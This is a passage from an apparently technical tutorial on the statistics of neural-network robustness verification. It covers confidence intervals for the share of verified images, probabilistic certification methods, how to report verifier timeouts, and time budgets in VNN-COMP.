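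A 95% confidence interval converts v into a range for p. The 95% describes the method and not any single result: over many random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The usual normal approximation puts p̂ into the formula for the standard error and treats the binomial distribution as a bell curve:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 60 of 100 images, this method gives 50.4% to 69.6%, close to what better methods give. The method fails when the sample is small or the share is near 0 or 1. The binomial distribution is then lopsided, while the bell curve is symmetric, so the interval can extend past 100%. For 19 of 20 images, it runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. The estimated standard error is also zero when the verifier proves every image, so for 100 of 100 the interval is the single point 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the other images.

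*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the bell curve, miss their stated coverage on small test sets. The paper is about language models, but the same statistics apply here because it scores each answer as right or wrong. It also considers two alternatives designed for yes-or-no data, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

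### Two better intervals

The Wilson interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that p instead of from p̂. The condition is |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

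If 60 of 100 sampled images are robust, the interval is (0.619 ± 0.098)/1.038, or 50.2% to 69.1%. Its centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed share, as if the researcher had added about four images to the sample, half of them robust. This keeps the interval between 0 and 100% and stops it from shrinking to a point when all 100 images are robust, in which case it runs from 96.3% to 100%.

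The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end, L, is the share at which v or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its upper end, U, is the share at which v or fewer would have that probability:

Σ (i from v to n) n!/(i!(n − i)!) × L^i × (1 − L)^(n − i) = 0.025,

Σ (i from 0 to v) n!/(i!(n − i)!) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.025.

Statistical software solves these equations using quantiles of the beta distribution. L is the 2.5% quantile with parameters v and n − v + 1, and U is the 97.5% quantile with parameters v + 1 and n − v. For v = 60 and n = 100, the interval is 49.7% to 69.7%.

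The methods differ most when nearly every image is robust. Suppose the true share is 99% and the sample has 100 images. All 100 will be robust in about 37% of samples, and the normal approximation then gives the single point 100%, which misses the true share. Its intervals contain the true share in only 63% of samples, compared with 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson's coverage, the share of samples whose interval contains the true value, never falls below 95%, but its intervals are somewhat wider. It is the safer choice when a safety argument rests on the lower end of the interval, while Wilson's coverage is usually closer to 95% on average.

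If the verifier proves every sampled image, only the lower end of the confidence interval matters, and a one-sided bound assigns the whole 5% risk of error to that end. The bound L is the share at which n successes in a row would have a probability of 5%, so L^n = 0.05 and L = 0.05^(1/n). For 100 proofs in 100 attempts, L is 97.0%, so nearly 300 images in a test set with 10,000 correctly classified images could still lack robustness.

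### Intervals for 20 to 1,000 images

The last column of the table gives the one-sided lower bound. The other intervals are two-sided, and all are at the 95% level.

| Images checked | 60% verified, Wilson | 60% verified, Clopper-Pearson | 90% verified, Wilson | All verified, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38.7% to 78.1% | 36.1% to 80.9% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 86.1% |
| 50 | 46.2% to 72.4% | 45.2% to 73.6% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 94.2% |
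| 100 | 50.2% to 69.1% | 49.7% to 69.7% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 97.0% |
| 200 | 53.1% to 66.5% | 52.9% to 66.8% | 85.1% to 93.4% | 98.5% |
| 500 | 55.6% to 64.2% | 55.6% to 64.3% | 87.1% to 92.3% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 56.9% to 63.0% | 56.9% to 63.1% | 88.0% to 91.7% | 99.7% |

A sample of 100 images can distinguish a network that is robust on 60% of images from one that is robust on 30%, but it can't show whether the share is 55% or 65%. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many images.

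Multiplying both ends of the interval by the network's known accuracy gives an interval for its verified accuracy. If the network classifies 70% of the test set correctly and 60 of 100 sampled correctly classified images are verified, the interval for its verified accuracy is 35.1% to 48.3%.

Papers seldom report such intervals. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness and found no confidence intervals in any of them. Across the papers, the largest gain ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points. For comparison, the interval for a result of 60 out of 100 images extends about 9 to 10 points on either side of 60%.

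The binomial interval also applies only to one trained network, not to the training method. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks with different random seeds. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images verified differed by as much as 83 percentage points between the best and worst networks. Checking more images would narrow each network's interval but not the gap between networks, so a claim about a training method needs several trained networks as well as enough images.

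### The size of the test set hardly matters

The binomial model does not account for the fact that checked images are no longer unknown. If n images are checked from a pool of N, the exact standard error is the binomial one multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). With N = 10,000 and n = 100, this factor is √(9,900/9,999) = 0.995, and the standard error falls from 4.90 to 4.87 points, a negligible change. With 1,000 images checked, the factor is 0.949, so the interval is about 5% narrower.

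A sample of 100 images gives nearly the same precision for a pool of 10,000 as for a pool of a million. A small sample is imprecise because it contains few images, and covering only 1% of the test set adds almost nothing to that imprecision.

The correction separates the conclusion about the test set from the one about future images. If a verifier settled all 10,000 test images and proved 60% of them robust, the robust share of the test set would be exactly 60%, with no sampling error. But the test set is itself a sample of the images the network might receive, so the 95% interval for future images would still run from about 59% to 61%.

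### Future images

That interval holds only if future images come from the same distribution as the test images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks designed to be easy to certify, points out that researchers can access the data distribution only through a finite test set. A larger sample from that set can't show how a new camera or a change in the weather would affect the results.

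If the size of the change is known, it limits the error. The total variation distance, Λ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. "This image is robust" is such an event, so the robust share can't change by more than Λ. If Λ is 0.05 between the correctly classified images in the test set and those in the future, the range of 50% to 69% widens to about 45% to 74%. Λ is very hard to measure for photographs, so authors usually have to argue that it is small.

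Future images come without labels, and *Lipschitz Thinking* stresses that certification shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. To estimate the chance that a new image is both correctly classified and robust, a user needs the verified accuracy, which is a share of all images, rather than the share of correctly classified images that were verified.

Local robustness covers the worst change to an image, but the statistical conclusion assumes the image itself is drawn at random. An attacker who can choose the starting image will look for one of the 40% that aren't robust.

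### Why no sample shows that a network is robust

"The network is robust" could mean that it is locally robust at every possible input. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that no classifier on real-valued inputs is robust in this sense at any radius above zero, unless it gives every input the same class. They argued that if a network puts two inputs in different classes, the class must change somewhere on the straight line between them. Inputs of both classes lie within any distance of that point, however small, so the network isn't robust there.

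One example uses a linear classifier with a single input feature, trained on five points, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The learned boundary is at about 0.6946, so all five points are robust at any radius below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary. A check of the training data at such a radius would find 100% robustness, even though an input at the boundary is not robust at any radius.

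The result also holds for digital images, whose pixels usually have 256 brightness levels instead of a continuous range, if the radius is at least one brightness step. A program can turn any image into any other one brightness step at a time, and if the network assigns the two images different classes, the network's output must change class at some step.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that common test practice is misguided. They criticise VNN-COMP for drawing its inputs at random from datasets, and write that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". This is a sound objection to the claim that a network is robust everywhere, but it doesn't affect a proof about a particular image, which holds whatever happens at other inputs, or an estimate of the share of images that have such proofs. Many boundary inputs may also be images with no right answer, such as a blend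 of a 1 and a 7, where a change of class does no harm.

They anticipate the reply that only realistic inputs matter. They answer that a distribution inferred from a tiny fraction of all inputs may be wrong, and that odd inputs are unlikely under it but still possible. Both points are correct, and they are reasons to state which distribution a statistical claim is based on. The claim is still valid for that distribution.

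### A direct test with 100 and 400 images

Bosman and colleagues tested whether a sample of 100 images was large enough for their study of robustness distributions. For each image, they searched for the largest radius at which a verifier could prove robustness. They did this for 100 random MNIST training images and for 400 others, dropped the misclassified ones, and compared the two sets of radii on five networks.

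| Network | Mean radius, 100 images | Mean radius, 400 images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu_9_200 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.716 |
| net_256x4 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.640 |
| net_256x6 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.995 |
| nn | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.81 |
| net_256x2 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.296 |

The p-values come from a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of images verified in each sample at every radius and takes the largest difference. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as a detected difference, and none came close.

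With samples of 100 and 400, however, the test detects a gap only if it reaches about 1.36 × √(1/100 + 1/400) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. For the network called nn, which classified only 80 of the 100 images correctly, the threshold is about 17 points. The result rules out gross errors in the sample of 100, but the test could easily have missed a difference such as 60% versus 70% at some radius. The means also agree closely, which is some further reassurance.

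In the same experiment, Bosman and colleagues also tested whether the radii followed a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With 100 images, the radii of four of the five networks passed. With 400, the test no longer supported a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of discrete values. But the same pattern would appear if the true distribution departed slightly from log-normal and 100 images were too few to reveal the difference.

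They also compared training images with test images on 12 networks and found no significant difference. They take this as a sign that such distributions carry over to unseen inputs. With about 100 images on each side, however, the comparison can only detect differences of about 19 points or more. The mean radius was lower on the test images for ten networks and equal for the other two. This could be a small real difference or chance, since all 12 networks used the same test images and a slightly harder set would have lowered most of the means together.

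### Guarantees for a whole distribution

Some newer methods are designed to support claims about unchecked inputs. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) limit the claim to inputs on which the network is confident. Confidence is the network's score for its chosen class, scaled between 0 and 1. Exact methods for proving robustness at all confident inputs had handled only networks with a few hundred parameters, so Blohm and colleagues bound the probability of an exception instead.

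Their procedure draws random inputs and records two numbers for each: the network's confidence and the radius up to which a local check finds it robust. For any confidence level κ, the smallest radius recorded among inputs with at least that confidence becomes the promised radius, ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw, the following then holds for all confidence levels that occur often enough in the sample:

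P(radius below ρ, given confidence of at least κ) < τ / p_min.

Here τ is a small probability that the user chooses, and p_min is the smallest share of inputs that a confidence level may cover. The proof relies on an ε-net, a set of points with at least one in every region of a given shape whose probability is at least τ. Each region consists of the inputs with a confidence above one value and a radius below another. Only an input's confidence and radius determine whether it is in a region, so the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

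The required sample is still large. With δ = 0.01, τ = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, the method needs 31,635 inputs to bring the chance of an exception below 5%. Bringing it below 1%, with τ = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, takes 989,534. A claim about one radius and one confidence level, both fixed in advance, would need far fewer. If 90 random inputs above that confidence level all proved robust, the binomial model would put the share of exceptions below 5% with 99% confidence, since 0.95^90 is just under 0.01. Much of the larger sample is needed because the guarantee covers every combination of radius and confidence at once.

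Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantee in 230 trials on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and it held on unseen test images in 211. It failed in 2 of the 80 trials that used a fast incomplete verifier for the local check, and in 17 of the 150 that used an attack. An attack can give too large a radius, so a guarantee based on its results doesn't rule out all counterexamples. But Blohm and colleagues suggest that many of the failures may instead have occurred because their samples differed from the test images. They had too few real images, so they made the samples by adding random noise to validation images.

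They also worked out how such a mismatch weakens the result. If the sampled distribution is at a total variation distance Λ from the real one, the bound becomes (τ + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the settings that gave 5%, a distance of 0.01 raises the bound to 31%.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) give up certainty about individual inputs to save computing time. They start from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a robustness guarantee from how often the network predicts each class. In their main example, on ImageNet photographs, this takes 2,000 network runs per image. They replace this guarantee with a rule that needs less computation to accept or reject each input, and they use unlabelled calibration images to decide how strict the rule must be.

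The guarantee limits false approvals, cases where the rule accepts an input even though a perturbation has changed the network's answer. In the basic calibration, which ignores perturbations, a rule with K false approvals on n images is strict enough if (K + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the permitted rate. For α = 5% and n = 100, K can be at most 4. The full method tightens this condition to account for an attacker who perturbs the inputs.

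At a radius of 0.14, measured as straight-line distance across all pixels, 56% of the images passed the rule, while randomized smoothing certified 70%. The rule reduced the certification step from 1,950 network runs to one, and the total from 2,000 runs to 51, because predicting the label still takes 50.

Zargarbashi and colleagues call their guarantee marginal, meaning that it holds on average over future inputs. They contrast it with a pointwise guarantee, which holds for each input. An overall false-approval rate of 5% would allow a rate of 50% in a class that makes up a tenth of the images, if the other classes had no false approvals. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so the rate for one particular set may exceed α. The calibration images and the unperturbed future images must be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. A change in the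 kind of images the network receives would break this condition.

### Guarantees about random noise

Random sampling can also replace the proof for a single image. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduced PROVERO, which tests randomly perturbed copies of one image within the perturbation radius. It estimates the adversarial density, the share of such copies that the network misclassifies. The statistics are again binomial, but each draw is a perturbation of the same image instead of a different image.

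The user sets a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if the density is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. Between those values, it may return either answer. Estimating the density directly would take more than 55 million samples for θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO saves samples by first testing whether the density is far from the threshold, which takes few samples, and narrowing the test only if needed. If the true density is 0.3, it needs 4,246 samples.

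Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 MNIST networks, with 100 images and a limit of 600 seconds per image, and on five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden units. They set both θ and η to 0.001. PROVERO needs only a network's outputs, not its internal structure, so it works on networks too large for the verifiers they compared it with.

A low density of counterexamples is still a much weaker guarantee than a proof that none exist. Suppose a network misclassifies an image exactly when 20 particular pixels all lie in the upper half of their allowed ranges. A random copy meets this condition with probability 2^−20, about one in a million, so PROVERO would almost certainly return "yes". An attacker could still cause the error just by raising those 20 pixels to their highest allowed values.

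The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, one of which has a more distant nearest counterexample but misclassifies a larger share of the inputs around the image. Density is the right measure when changes come from random noise, or when a defence such as randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. Against an attacker, the distance to the nearest counterexample matters more, although Baluta and colleagues found that the radius at which density stays low correlates strongly with the smallest perturbations found by one common attack.

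Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume that Gaussian noise affects the input and prove bounds on the probability that the output stays safe, instead of estimating it. Their program divides the input space into boxes and uses CROWN to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It keeps splitting the most probable undecided boxes until the total probability of all undecided boxes is small enough. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 97% and the unsafe ones 1%, the chance of a safe output lies between 97% and 99%.

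Random samples only guide where the program splits the input space into boxes, so the bounds need no confidence level. The bounds do depend on the assumed noise, and they can leave an unsafe output possible. Li and colleagues tested the method on problems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where the networks have five inputs. A network that classifies MNIST images has 784, and the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

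### Studies that test verifiers

Many studies use small samples to find out what a verifier can do, which doesn't require an estimate of the network's robustness. If one program solves 80 of 100 instances within the time limit and another solves 60, the instances have served their purpose, even if they don't represent any real collection of images. VNN-COMP ranks verifiers, so the criticism by Izza and Marques-Silva doesn't undermine its rankings. The criticism would apply if someone took the contest results as evidence that the networks were safe to use.

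*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* takes this separation furthest. Each part of its generator targets one type of network or one known weakness of verifiers, and its settings make the instances gradually harder while keeping them robust. Every instance is therefore known to be robust before any verifier runs, and the results show only which verifiers can prove it.

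A study of this kind still needs statistics to draw conclusions beyond the instances it tested. "This verifier solves about 80% of such instances" is a claim about a population, and solving 80 of 100 sampled instances gives a 95% Wilson interval of 71% to 87%. The population consists of instances from the same generator or selection rules, so readers can tell where the 80% applies only if the paper describes that generator or those rules.

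## How to count images on which the solver ran out of time

When a verifier reaches its time limit, crashes or runs out of memory, it leaves the image's robustness unknown. The image may be robust but need more time to prove so, or it may have a counterexample that the search didn't find. When many images are unresolved, the published percentage can depend heavily on how authors count them.

### Bounds that need no assumption

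Suppose a researcher checks n images. The verifier proves v of them robust, falsifies f and leaves u unresolved, so v + f + u = n. Let x be the number of unresolved images that are in fact robust. Nobody knows x, but it lies between 0 and u. The robust share of the checked images is r = (v + x)/n, so

v/n ≤ r ≤ (v + u)/n = 1 − f/n.

The robust share equals the lower bound if every unresolved image has a counterexample, and the upper bound if none does. The bounds differ by u/n, the unresolved gap. If 50 of 100 images are verified, 30 are falsified and 20 are unresolved, the robust share is between 50% and 70%.

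These bounds hold as long as the proofs are sound and the counterexamples are real, regardless of how the researcher chose the images or why some were too difficult to resolve. Each proof raises the lower bound, and each counterexample reduces the upper bound. A study that runs only an attack and counts every surviving image as robust therefore reports an upper bound.

### Three ways to report the same result

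An author could count the unresolved images among these 100 as not robust and report 50%, or drop them and report 62.5% (50 of the remaining 80). The author could also report both bounds, 50% and 70%, where the upper bound counts the unresolved images as robust.

Counting unresolved images as not robust gives the verified share, which cannot overstate robustness. However, this share depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a faster computer can raise it. Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, made networks more robust but generally increased the computation needed to verify them. With a short time limit, a more robust network could therefore have a lower verified share.

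Dropping the unresolved images gives the share of resolved images that are robust. This figure lies between the two bounds, and it equals the robust share of all checked images only if unresolved images are robust as often as resolved ones. Authors who drop timeouts rarely have evidence that the two rates are equal.

Reporting both bounds takes one extra number. Listing the numbers of proofs, counterexamples and timeouts works equally well, because readers can then calculate any of the percentages. In 2018, Wang and colleagues listed 91 proofs, 476 counterexamples and 233 timeouts for a convolutional MNIST network, using 100 images at each of eight radii. The bounds for these 800 instances are 11.4% and 40.5%, while dropping the timeouts gives 16.0%.

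### Why dropping timeouts biases the result

Let q = v/(v + f) be the percentage after dropping, g = u/n the unresolved gap, and λ the robust share of the unresolved images. Then r = (1 − g)q + gλ, and the error from dropping is

q − r = g(q − λ).

The error is small if few images are unresolved or if λ is close to q. There is little reason to expect λ to be close to q, because whether the solver finishes in time depends on how difficult the image is. The solver tends to find a proof quickly when the margin stays far above zero, and a counterexample quickly when the network misclassifies much of the box around the image. The unresolved images are mostly those where neither is true.

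The radius affects how many images time out. Wang and colleagues measured radii in brightness levels out of 255. On the convolutional MNIST network, at most 1 of the 100 images timed out at radii of 1 to 3 levels, and 12 did at a radius of 5. The number jumped to 90 at a radius of 10, then fell to 80 at 15 and 45 at 25. They attribute a similar pattern on their other MNIST networks to proofs being easy at small radii and counterexamples being common enough to find easily at large ones. At a radius of 10, dropping the timeouts would leave a percentage based on 10 images.

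The direction of the bias depends on which kind of answer the verifier finds more readily. Let a be the share of robust images that it proves within the time limit, and b the share of non-robust images that it falsifies. Then v = a × r × n and f = b × (1 − r) × n, so

v/f = (a/b) × r/(1 − r).

Dropping the images that timed out gives the correct percentage only if the verifier resolves the same share of robust images as of non-robust ones. Suppose 60 of 100 images are robust. A verifier with a strong attack might prove 30 of the 60 robust and falsify 38 of the other 40. Dropping the timeouts then gives 30/68, or 44%. A verifier with good bounds and a weak attack might prove 55 and falsify only 10, which gives 55/65, or 85%. Counting all timeouts first as non-robust and then as robust gives a range of 30% to 62% for the first verifier and 55% to 90% for the second. Both ranges contain the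 true 60%.

Dropping unresolved images distorts the result more when the sample is very small. Wang and colleagues checked ten images on their self-driving network. At a radius of one brightness level, they had five proofs, no counterexamples and five unresolved images. Dropping the unresolved images would give 100% robust, while the bounds are 50% to 100%. At two levels, they had one proof, two counterexamples and seven unresolved images. Dropping those seven would give 33%, while the bounds are 10% to 80%.

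### Eight verifiers on the same 2,500 instances

König and colleagues compared five verifiers running on CPUs and three running on GPUs, with a limit of one hour per instance. One category had 25 ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, with 100 images per network and ε = 0.012. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The combined rows count an instance as solved if at least one verifier in the group solved it.

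| Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | Lower bound | Unresolved dropped | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 0 | 307 | 2,193 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Marabou | 6 | 394 | 2,100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 84.2% |
| Neurify | 20 | 895 | 1,585 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 64.2% |
| nnenum | 26 | 50 | 2,424 | 1.0% | 34.2% | 98.0% |
| VeriNet | 20 | 821 | 1,659 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 67.2% |
| All five CPU verifiers | 26 | 946 | 1,528 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 62.2% |
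| All three GPU verifiers | 102 | 2,262 | 136 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 9.5% |

Dropping the unresolved instances gives a robust share of 2.2% with Neurify and 34.2% with nnenum on the same networks and images. The two programs proved similar numbers of instances robust, but nnenum found far fewer counterexamples. Both figures are wrong, because the GPU results show that the robust share is between 4.1% and 9.5%.

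The GPU proofs alone show that the combined CPU result of 2.7%, although based on 972 solved instances, is too low as an estimate for all the instances. Of the 1,528 instances that the CPU verifiers left unresolved, at least 76 were robust (102 − 26) and at least 1,316 were not (2,262 − 946). The robust share of the unresolved instances was therefore between 5.0% and 13.9%, compared with 2.7% of the resolved ones.

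On the 2,500 MNIST instances with ReLU networks, dropping timeouts made the robust share too high instead of too low. The GPU verifiers proved 2,180 instances robust and falsified 128, so the robust share was 94.5% with timeouts dropped. But the CPU verifiers found counterexamples for 169 of the same instances, so the true share can't exceed 93.2%. The GPU verifiers' proofs show that it is at least 87.2%. Whenever several sound verifiers have checked the same instances, researchers can combine the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound in this way.

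On CIFAR-10, errors stopped the CPU verifiers more often than timeouts did. Each verifier returned errors on at least 1,400 instances, mostly because it could not handle the network's structure, and none timed out on more than 521, so a longer time limit would have helped little. Each network had 100 images, so the figure of 1,400 suggests that the verifiers could not handle 14 of the 25 networks at all. An author could reasonably leave out an unsupported network if they state that the percentage covers only the remaining networks.

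Whether misclassified images were removed also affects what these percentages mean. König and colleagues report sampling 100 images per network and do not mention removing misclassified ones, though they mention that filter when describing VNN-COMP 2022. The safest reading is that the percentages are shares of all sampled images, averaged over 25 networks. Any misclassified images would then be among the falsified instances. If there were 1,000 of them (an invented figure) and the GPU verifiers had falsified them all, the bounds for the 1,500 correctly classified instances would be 6.8% and 15.9%. The gap would widen from 5.4 to 9.1 percentage points because the same 136 unresolved instances would be divided by a smaller total.

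### Studies with few timeouts

The choice of convention matters much less when the solver resolves nearly every instance. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to study circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to reproduce its behaviour on some task. They checked whether a circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every small change to a batch of images. Each batch contained three images that the network predicted correctly or, for one network that predicts a number, with a small error.

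The verifier could run branch and bound for up to 45 seconds per query. Hadad and colleagues reported robustness only for batches on which the verifier reached a result for circuits found by an ordinary sampling method. Their percentages and numbers of batches imply the following counts for those circuits.

| Dataset | Batches | Timeouts | Robust, timeouts dropped | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
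| MNIST | 100 | 1 | 19.2% | 19.0% to 20.0% |
| Traffic signs | 129 | 2 | 27.6% | 27.1% to 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1 | 46.5% | 46.0% to 47.0% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 100 | 5 | 9.5% | 9.0% to 14.0% |

The paper's method, which uses the verifier while building the circuit, produced circuits that were robust in 100% of the reported cases. Even the upper bounds for the sampling method are far below that, so dropping the timeouts does not affect the comparison. However, because the timeouts were dropped, the true share for TaxiNet could be almost 1.5 times the reported 9.5%.

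Timeouts were more common in the experiments that varied the tolerance, averaging 3.6% on MNIST and 8.6% on TaxiNet. These rates can be large compared with a small robust share. For example, one TaxiNet setting had a reported robust share of 6.1%. If 8.6% of its batches timed out, the upper bound on that share would be about 14%, more than twice the reported figure.

Bosman and colleagues faced the same problem when searching for the largest radius at which each image was provably robust. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003, times out at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds a counterexample at 0.009, the largest robust radius is at least 0.003 and below 0.009. In such cases they recorded the conservative value, here 0.003, and kept the image in the sample.

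Timeouts or errors affected 61 (about 2.7%) of their 2,301 radius estimates in this way. Across all the search settings they tried on training images, 3,432 of 107,495 individual queries timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory. Most of these failures did not affect the radius estimates, because a proof at a larger radius or a counterexample at a smaller one settles the query anyway.

Their results also bound the share of robust images at any chosen radius. The lower bound is the share of images with a proof at that radius or a larger one, and the upper bound is the share without a counterexample at that radius or a smaller one. An image is unresolved only if the chosen radius falls between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest radius with a counterexample. Because so few estimates were affected, the bounds are close together for these small MNIST networks. For larger networks on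 CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, so many queries failed that Bosman and colleagues considered complete verification too computationally demanding to give dependable distributions. The conservative radii are still valid for those networks, but they may be far below the true ones.

### Adding sampling error to the bounds

The bounds so far describe only the checked images. If those images are a random sample, bounds for the whole test set also have sampling error. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data can narrow it only to a range, however large the sample. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, derived confidence intervals for such quantities, using the average of a variable with missing values as their main example. An unresolved image is a missing value that could be 0 (not robust) or 1 (robust), so their results apply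 directly.

The two estimated bounds, v/n and 1 − f/n, are ordinary sample shares with binomial standard errors (the previous section explains binomial intervals). Call these s_L and s_U. The interval extends both bounds outwards:

v/n − C × s_L to 1 − f/n + C × s_U.

With C = 1.96, the interval contains the whole range between the true bounds in about 95% of large samples. Imbens and Manski point out that a researcher who only wants the interval to contain the true share can use a smaller C. If the gap between the bounds is wide, the true share can be close to only one of them, so the interval will almost never miss it at the other end. The full 5% risk of error can then go to one end, which gives C = 1.645.

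That value is too small when the gap is narrow, because the interval can then miss the true share at either end. With no gap at all, it would contain the true share in only 90% of samples. Imbens and Manski therefore choose C to satisfy

Φ(C + g/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, g is the unresolved gap and s is the larger of the two standard errors. The solution moves smoothly from 1.96 with no gap to 1.645 with a wide one. For 59 verified, 39 falsified and 2 unresolved images, it is about 1.80.

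Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that this result relies on an assumption that Imbens and Manski had not stated. The estimate of the gap must be superefficient, which here means that it becomes unusually precise as the gap approaches zero. Unresolved images meet this condition because the standard error of the unresolved share, √(g(1 − g)/n), shrinks to zero along with g.

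For the sample with 50 verified, 30 falsified and 20 unresolved images, s_L is 5.0 points and s_U is 4.6 points. The gap is four times the larger standard error, so C is 1.645 and the interval runs from 41.8% to 77.5%. Using C = 1.96 to cover the whole range gives 40.2% to 79.0%. In small samples, or when a bound is near 0 or 100%, it is safer to take the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for v and the upper one for v + u. Here those limits are 39.8% and 78.8%.

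A larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty from unresolved images. In the table, the proportions stay at 50% verified, 30% falsified and 20% unresolved as the sample grows. For comparison, the table also shows a sample in which the verifier resolved every image and proved 60% robust.

| Images checked | Interval with 20% unresolved | Interval with none unresolved |
|---|---|---|
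| 100 | 41.8% to 77.5% | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 400 | 45.9% to 73.8% | 55.2% to 64.8% |
| 1,000 | 47.4% to 72.4% | 57.0% to 63.0% |
| 10,000 | 49.2% to 70.8% | 59.0% to 61.0% |

As more images are added, the interval narrows toward 60% if none are unresolved. If a fifth are unresolved, it narrows toward the range from 50% to 70% but never becomes narrower than 20 points, because the added images run into the time limit about as often as the earlier ones did.

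Only resolving more of the images that timed out can close the gap. Checking 400 images instead of 100 narrows the interval from 35.8 to 27.9 points. Keeping the original 100 images and resolving 10 of the 20 that timed out, with five proofs and five counterexamples, would narrow it to about 26 points.

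## Choosing the number of images and the time limit under a fixed budget

A researcher with a fixed budget has to balance testing more images, which reduces sampling error, against allowing more time per image, which reduces the share left unresolved.

### What a run costs

Let t_i be the time a verifier needs to settle image i, and T the time limit. The verifier stops when it has an answer or reaches the limit, so the image costs whichever is smaller, t_i or T. The total for n images is

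min(t_1, T) + min(t_2, T) + … + min(t_n, T) ≤ nT.

The total time reaches nT only if every image runs to the limit. Suppose ten images need 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 40, 300 and more than 600 seconds. With a limit of 600 seconds, verification takes 962 seconds, compared with a maximum of 6,000, and one image remains unresolved. With a limit of 60 seconds, it takes 182 seconds and two images remain unresolved. The longer limit therefore takes 780 more seconds to settle one more image.

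Raising the limit by one second adds one second for every image still running and nothing for the others. If g(T) is the share of images still unresolved at time T, the mean cost per image, c(T), therefore grows at the rate g(T):

c(T) = ∫ g(u) du, from u = 0 to T.

When a quarter of the images are unresolved, each extra second of limit costs a quarter of a second per image on average.

Starting the verifier and loading the network also take time. VNN-COMP measures this overhead by running each verifier on trivial networks, and adjusts the time limits accordingly. The overhead matters most when limits are short. A five-second startup would use a quarter of a 20-second limit but less than 1% of a 600-second one.

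### The six-hour cap in VNN-COMP

The contest caps nT, the sum of the time limits, at six hours per benchmark. Proposers can divide those hours as they like, and their choices in the 2025 contest report by Kaulen and colleagues differ greatly.

| Benchmark, 2025 | Inputs | Instances | Limit | Sum of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentences | 1,080 | 20 s | 6.0 h |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h |
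| ACAS Xu | Aircraft positions and speeds | 186 | 116 s | 6.0 h |
| Traffic signs | Photographs | 45 | 480 s | 6.0 h |

The script for one benchmark of small artificial networks takes the time limit as input and includes as many networks as fit into six hours. For another benchmark, ReluSplitter's proposers used results from earlier contests to shorten the time limits on existing instances, then allowed three times as long for the harder versions they generated.

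The 2026 contest kept the cap, although Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks that exceed it, at 15.0 and 11.5 hours. Neither involves classifying images. The benchmark of 180 image instances, of which α,β-CROWN solved 152, allows only 1.5 hours in total, or 30 seconds per instance. Its proposers chose a short limit to encourage fast verification. A benchmark for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, allows six hours for just 18 instances, an average of 20 minutes each.

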